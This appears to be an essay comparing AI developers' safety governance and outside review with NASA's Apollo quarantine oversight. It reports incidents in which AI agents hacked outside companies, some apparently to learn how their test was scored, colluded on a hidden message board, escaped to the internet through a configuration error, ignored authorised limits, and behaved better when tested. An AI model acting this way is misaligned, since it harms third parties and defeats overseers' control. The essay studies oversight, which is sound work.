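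- It remains a committee of the nonprofit's board, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported from the Delaware attorney general's statement that it can stop the release of a new product.
- The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not stockholders' financial interests, according to the agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025).
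- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, must not sit on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that OpenAI must give the state advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The SSC can therefore halt a release, a power that NASA has never expressly given its planetary protection officer. OpenAI would have to notify the state of Delaware before removing this power, so it could not do so as quietly as it could edit its own framework.

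Whether the committee would use the power is harder to judge. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that when the restructuring took effect, the two boards were identical except for Kolter, who sat only on the nonprofit's, so any other member of the SSC must also have been a director of the company whose products it reviewed. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

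The rule about considering only the mission may also constrain directors less than it seems to. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. A director who believes humanity will be better off if OpenAI builds advanced AI before its rivals could vote for a hasty release and sincerely claim to be serving the mission.

The power to stop a release also doesn't address much of the danger, because a model can do harm during training or testing. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee quoted in Obsolete, said the SSC can also require OpenAI to reduce risks. That power could cover work inside the company, but the SSC would first have to learn about the problem, mainly from OpenAI's leaders.

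### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic gave a large part of this work to one person, the responsible scaling officer. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether the company could train or release a model, and informed the board before going ahead. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. He understands the models and would be hard to push aside, but he also leads the science that produces them and owns part of the company. This is a little like NASA making the head of its Science Mission Directorate the planetary protection officer.

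The same policy let staff report possible violations to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. However, a complaint about a release could go to the officer, who was one of the two people who had approved it. He had to tell the board about violations that posed a serious risk, but he himself judged how serious they were.

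Anthropic's more unusual safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees own no shares and elect some of the company's directors, eventually a majority. They can therefore change who runs Anthropic, although a large enough majority of stockholders can alter the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The trust's role in particular decisions is narrower. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the trust and the board must both approve when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by a model's "marginal risk", which is the danger it adds to what competitors' models have already created.

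| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays? | Leadership appoints the SAG; the SSC consists of the nonprofit's directors | Anthropic employs the officer; the trust elects some directors |
| Who sets the standard? | OpenAI's leadership, with the SAG's advice | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust |
| Who sees the evidence? | The SAG reads staff reports; the SSC can demand reports | The officer has direct access; the board and the trust depend on reports |
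| Who can stop a release? | The chief executive or the SSC | The chief executive and the officer, or the board; the trust when its approval is required |
| Who settles disputes? | The chief executive, then the board | The chief executive and the officer, then the board |

The entries for Anthropic follow the 2025 policy, except for the trust's power of approval, which came with version 3.0.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

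A company that writes its own safety rule can also repeal it. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy dates from September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). In effect, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The pause was never fully automatic. Under the 2025 version, if Anthropic could not immediately put in place the stronger safeguards a model required, it would act to "reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could.

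Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company no longer pledges to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's main argument was that stopping alone would not make the world safer. If careful developers stopped and others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer study the most capable models or influence how the industry handled them. The company also had practical reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it doubted that any single company could build some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by a foreign government.

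Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise of more disclosure. It now publishes Risk Reports, in which it assesses the overall risk and the risk its own models add, and explains why it decided to continue. GovAI points out that Anthropic can use these reports to announce that the industry as a whole has become unacceptably dangerous, even while it proceeds itself.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, read an early draft and found the change understandable. But he worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that prompted anyone to raise the alarm. The new policy also moves away from common practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a shared feature of developers' policies.

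Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, and an honest policy is better than a promise the company did not expect to keep. But Anthropic has withdrawn the pledge in the situation where it was most useful, when a competitor is a month behind and the company's leaders badly want to continue. A developer far ahead of its rivals loses little by pausing and hardly needs a rule requiring it.

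OpenAI has a similar provision. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it remains more protective than the rival. Judging marginal risk is a problem because every developer can use the same reasoning. Once two companies have released models that can help an attacker, a third can truthfully say that its own adds little risk. By the same logic, NASA could justify sending a dirtier lander to Mars because another agency had already done so.

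Nobody outside Anthropic had a vote on version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust may have had some influence through the directors it elects. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and the leadership decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties in Europe and leaves practices that go beyond the law to the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI can rewrite those practices most freely. NASA has sometimes done much the same with its own rules. For example, it moved the Curiosity rover to a new planetary protection category after engineers had departed from the plan for the old one.

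### What made the companies stop in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a group of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its later technical report, OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to the attack and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier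 AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports Altman's explanation that OpenAI had committed to intervene when its models' abilities began to outpace its safety work.

Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or his delegate, and it is unclear whether the SAG or the SSC asked for it. The evidence about Astra came from OpenAI's own tests. The Hugging Face attack harmed an outside company, though presumably far less than the framework's definition of severe harm requires.

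OpenAI also changed who could stop work day to day. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated monitors now watch the training and testing of its stronger models whenever they use tools. If an alert suggests a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the teams responsible are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue, as it was when James Goddard demanded strict quarantine from NASA in 1965. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

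The Critical threshold was a less reliable check on development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached the thresholds. OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days later. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level, and OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers two days later. The framework allowed development to continue once OpenAI had specified strong enough safeguards. Those safeguards may well have been adequate, but OpenAI both set the requirements and judged that it had met them.

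The second pause began around 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had contained the incident. The company then set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so harm had spread well beyond one company, even if this incident caused little.

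OpenAI announced its most precautionary decision on 28 September, during the second pause. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal safety tests the model did not reliably keep to what OpenAI had authorised it to do. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, called the delay a good decision.

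In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said a model must now pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to employee use to public release. It also said the company's judgments "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. This could be loose wording, but it is weaker than the framework's requirement that the SAG assess every covered release.

Anthropic also stopped some work that summer. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The company acted on its own findings, but again after outsiders had been harmed. Six months earlier, Anthropic had given up its general pledge to pause, so the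 episode shows that a company can stop work without one. However, a pause to repair faulty test environments is easier to accept than an indefinite halt made necessary because nobody knows how to make a model safe.

### When safety staff disagree

Staff who think their leaders have made a bad decision can use OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, under which any employee may report a possible violation of the framework. But the framework has no equivalent of NASA's formal dissent process, with its written arguments and appeals.

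Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, one of the outside groups that examined the attack. All three had recently publicly expressed alarm about the risks of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

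OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired give incompatible accounts of the dismissals. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says that communicating with METR was part of his job, and that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had done it but put nothing in writing. Balesni denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

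Neither outsiders nor most of the staff can tell who is right, which is a problem even if OpenAI acted properly. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, but safety researchers who do not know what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safer to say less. On 8 October the three wrote to the SSC, warning that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and asking the company to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

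The letter went to the right body, since the SSC is the part of OpenAI least dependent on the chief executive. But the people who wrote it had already lost their jobs. Members of the Apollo quarantine committee, by contrast, could take their worries to the press and then return to their own agencies or universities.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies have an established way of dividing responsibility for risk, the three-lines-of-defence model. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied it to AI developers:

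- The first line consists of the people who create the risk and manage it from day to day, such as the researchers who train a model and the managers who release it.
- The second line consists of specialists who advise the first, set limits for it and check its work.
- The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board instead of to management.

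Each line is meant to catch what the one before it misses. If a research team tests a model carelessly, the risk specialists should notice. If the specialists stop looking closely because they want to be helpful, the auditors should find out and tell the directors. The three lines are also useful as a list, because a company that tries to fill them in may discover that nobody is responsible for some risk.

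Jonas Schuett argued for the third line, internal audit, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He argued that dangerous abilities can emerge in a model unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that a developer can do little to prevent harm once the model is in use, so directors need their own way to find out whether safety procedures work. He also acknowledged that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors' ability to recognise bad practices. The last limit is serious in AI because experts still disagree about what makes a good safety test.

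The evidence on whether developers have such functions is thin. Schuett concluded that developers did not seem to follow best practice in governing risk. METR's survey found that companies' policies commonly include plans for internal and external oversight, but this does not establish that the plans are being carried out. OpenAI's framework fits the first two lines fairly well, with its research teams in the first and the SAG in the second. It mentions internal audits only in connection with security. The SAG is also an awkward second line because its members are company leaders, some of whom may run the work under review.

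Internal audit would be most useful to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee can already stop a release and demand reports, but the reports come from the people who want to release the model. If the committee appointed an auditor whom the chief executive could not dismiss, it would have a separate source of information, although OpenAI would still pay the auditor.

Some critics in banking have questioned whether the divisions in the three lines of defence model are real barriers or exist only on the organisation chart. Specialists in the second line and auditors in the third may each rely on the other to catch mistakes. NASA's "silent safety" system before the Challenger disaster shows that a safety office can exist on paper and do little.

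### How the companies differ from NASA

Like NASA's planetary protection officer, safety teams inside AI developers work for an employer that pays them, controls most of what they see and can overrule them. The officer's last appeal goes to the NASA Administrator, who also wants the mission to fly, just as OpenAI's chief executive wants its models to sell.

The largest difference is rivalry. NASA may dislike losing a race to Mars, but a delay will not put it out of business. Toner told WBOI that AI companies all say they want to develop the technology responsibly, but that the question is whether the public can trust them to do so when a competitor is close behind. OpenAI's leaders seem to share this concern. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies in September, although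 they may find it hard to agree on one. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* later reported that OpenAI wanted developers to prove they had adequate safeguards before crossing shared thresholds, partly so that careful companies would not lose business to careless ones.

AI developers also lose less time by stopping. A missed launch window delays a Mars mission by about two years, while OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. This may help explain why the companies paused several times within a few months, while NASA has rarely delayed a launch over contamination. However, a short pause gives a safety team time to repair a known fault but little time to look for unknown ones.

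The other difference is that employees of AI developers often hold shares in the company, which may be worth far more than their salaries. If a safety researcher holds $2 million in shares and a delay she recommends lowers their value by 2%, she loses $40,000, while a planetary protection officer who delays a launch loses nothing directly. Equity may make some researchers more willing to object, because one who has already sold valuable shares can afford to resign, and a disaster would also lower the share price.

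Shares can also give an employer leverage over people who leave. Until 2024, OpenAI warned departing staff in exit documents that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public. Anthropic's trustees have no shares, so they resemble the outside members of the Apollo committee more than anyone else at either company does. But the trustees do not run the tests, and they usually learn about a dangerous model from the company that built it.

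## Outside reviewers and auditors of AI developers

The outside members of the Apollo quarantine committee, the ICBC, had their own mandates, a say in the laboratory's requirements before construction began, and some power to refuse. No outsider has all three when dealing with a frontier AI developer, but by late 2026 developers and governments had given outsiders some of them through several arrangements.

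### Review by invitation

An invited reviewer has the weakest position, because the developer decides whether to invite one, what the reviewer may look at and whether to ask again. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI limited the period they could study to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the following days, when agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work.

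The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how their test would be scored.

METR could ask for data but could not take it directly from OpenAI's systems. For the first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR was never able to question the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to that model.

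Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. The reading agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. The ICBC also had to rely on NASA's laboratory, although that laboratory was not under suspicion.

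METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI also limited METR to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in METR's private report. METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, the cuts had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

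METR also admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected its judgment while drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stood by its findings. The admission is to METR's credit, but it shows that needing another invitation can affect a reviewer's judgment. Health officials on the ICBC did not face this pressure because they did not need NASA to invite them back.

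According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should go further by trying to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. Even after an investigation like this, the investigators could only report their findings.

Invited reviews can also happen before anything goes wrong. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models to study the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. The review covered a danger that a test just before release would miss, but only at companies willing to take part.

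The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so it does not need developers' money, but it does need their cooperation because British law does not oblige them to submit models for testing. It also cannot block a release. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The American testers got round most of the built-in safeguards they tried. The two institutes published their results in November, about a month after Anthropic released the model.

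The American government has since arranged to see some powerful models before their public release. PPC Land reports that an order President Trump signed in 2026 provides for a 30-day review, down from 90 days in a draft that industry had opposed. It describes the aim as giving the government visibility, which is much less than the power to block a release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders start too late if they test only a finished model. (Apollo Research studies AI safety and has no connection with the Moon programme.) The Hugging Face attack happened well before that stage. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research therefore wants embedded evaluators, outsiders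 who work inside a developer with the same access as its employees.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such evaluators on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would match the promise. Anthropic's programme started first. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access".

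According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

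These are much better terms than METR had at OpenAI in August, and METR apparently had to bargain for them. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks then said Anthropic had recently become more open.

Some of Anthropic's evaluators have less freedom than METR. NDTV reports that the company is creating three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

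Payment by the developer is another problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture directly for an embedded evaluation led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should not have other significant business with the developer it assesses. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's fee, but it has an interest in preserving the partnership. Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds, which avoids this conflict but limits how many people the nonprofits can send.

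OpenAI took longer, naming four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes most of their assignments in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce describes its own assignment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
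| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably test its monitoring again | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and resources |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' inner workings to help monitor and correct training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

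The METR and Goodfire assignments could bring outsiders in while OpenAI is still training a model, when it can most easily change course. The ICBC had that advantage with the laboratory but not with the capsule. However, Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than oversight. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down.

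OpenAI keeps considerable control over what Apollo Research's assessors learn. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unflattering. OpenAI also chooses which employees the assessors may talk to, although Apollo Research can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

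Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work essential. The right is useful because it at least lets readers see where an assessor met resistance.

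Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that the company expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list.

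The restriction on talking to staff may be the most damaging, because employees may know about problems that nobody has written down. OpenAI's staff had reason to be cautious after the company dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputes his account of the dismissals, but employees who are afraid are unlikely to ask the company for permission to talk.

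Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He said that large banks have whole teams of examiners, and that six people given an employee's access also get an employee's volume of documents.

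Embedded evaluators differ from bank examiners more in authority than in numbers. A bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change what it does, while none of the published terms lets an embedded evaluator stop a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions.

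### Voluntary and compulsory audits

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive everyone's reports. This closely resembles banking's three lines of defence, with an outside reviewer added.

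The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree on the fee. The auditor reports to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems, but only the company can halt a model.

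The companies also control the standard that auditors apply. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the auditor's task as assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a weak safeguard was working as intended. The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually give auditors firmer criteria.

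Would-be auditors are also trying to shape those standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous outside assessment of developers' safety and security practices, and its many co-authors include METR's Chris Painter. Few people know the subject better, but organisations that carry out such assessments have a stake in how much auditing the rules require.

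Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, so developers could no longer decline to be audited. Developers will presumably choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits, which would give auditors a reason to keep their clients happy. Annual audits are also infrequent compared with model releases. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026 and had planned to release a successor the next month. An auditor who came once a year would mostly examine decisions the company had already carried out. That could still improve later decisions, but a developer would not need the auditor's approval for each release.

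California's SB 813, as drafted in 2025, would let the state's attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would gain a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. Each developer would choose its certifier from the approved bodies and presumably pay for the work. A certifier could not prevent a model's release, but it could withhold certification, much as the ICBC could withhold its certificate for the laboratory. Because a developer could choose the most lenient certifier, a great deal would depend on how closely the attorney general supervised the approved bodies.

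The 2025 text of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before conducting certain audits, and would give people a way to report misconduct. Developers would still choose and pay the auditors, who would gain no power over training or release. But auditors would have a reason to resist pressure from clients if they could lose their reputation with the state for writing a dishonest report.

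### The European Commission's powers

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, which can include the source code. A scientific panel, whose members must be independent of the developers, can also alert the Commission to a danger.

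The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls this a request, but a developer that ignores it may be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which neither side controls. The ICBC and NASA had no such court to settle their disputes, and OpenAI and its assessors don't have one either.

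The Commission can use these powers without being invited, and with public funding. But it also wants to promote the European AI industry, which gives it a mix of duties a little like the old Atomic Energy Commission's. The conflict is probably milder, because the most capable models come mainly from American and Chinese companies, which the European body has less reason to favour.

The larger weakness is that the Commission's strongest power is over sales. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model, which OpenAI told METR it had never intended for production. Banning its sale would not have prevented the attack. The Commission might have had more influence through GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market and supplied the rest of the agents.

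### How far the Apollo comparison holds

The health agencies' border powers predated plans for a Moon landing, and NASA could not take them away. Most outside evaluators of AI have only the powers a developer grants them by agreement. State attorneys general are probably the closest American equivalent to the health agencies, since they can apply general laws that companies did not write. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. He described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit may force a company to change, but it usually follows the harm, whereas the Public Health Service could have refused to admit an Apollo crew before anyone fell ill.

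The ICBC also oversaw only one agency, NASA, which could not switch to a more lenient committee. An AI developer that gave an outsider a veto, by contrast, might lose business to rivals that had not. This is a good argument for a rule that binds every developer, as the EU's does within its own market. Having several developers also helps oversight, because an organisation such as METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, can compare them. The ICBC had no second space agency to compare with NASA when NASA claimed that something was impossible.

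The timing of Apollo's quarantine review is harder to copy, because a crew came home on a known date and the committee could settle the quarantine conditions months ahead. A developer trains a model for months, lets its own staff use it, releases it, changes it afterwards and starts on the next one. Outsiders with a single chance to refuse approval would miss much of the danger, especially from internal use, which an approval at release does not cover. OpenAI's new safety reviews before each stage of a model's use would give outsiders several chances. The four assessors can contribute evidence, but their published assignments do not include approving a model at any of these stages.

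Developers can object that outsiders do not understand the models well enough to have such a power. NASA's engineers could have said the same about the health officials, and they would have been right about the capsule, because the committee had no engineers of its own to check their reasons for rejecting a filter. But James Goddard did not need to understand spacecraft to ask his question about life on the Moon, and the engineers were no better able than he was to predict what a lunar organism would do on Earth.

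The objection also applies unevenly to AI. SecureBio probably knows more about pathogens than most people who train models. Anthropic's staff know more than SecureBio about how Anthropic's models work. METR and Apollo Research employ people who do much the same kind of research as developers' safety teams. Even the developer may not understand an incident well at first. METR found that OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack was still changing while the investigators were on site.

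Much of what outside reviewers lack is staff, time and data, which a developer or a law could provide. OpenAI originally planned to give the investigators two days, but it let them return twice and eventually provided about four times as many transcripts. METR says it significantly expanded and revised its report after each return.
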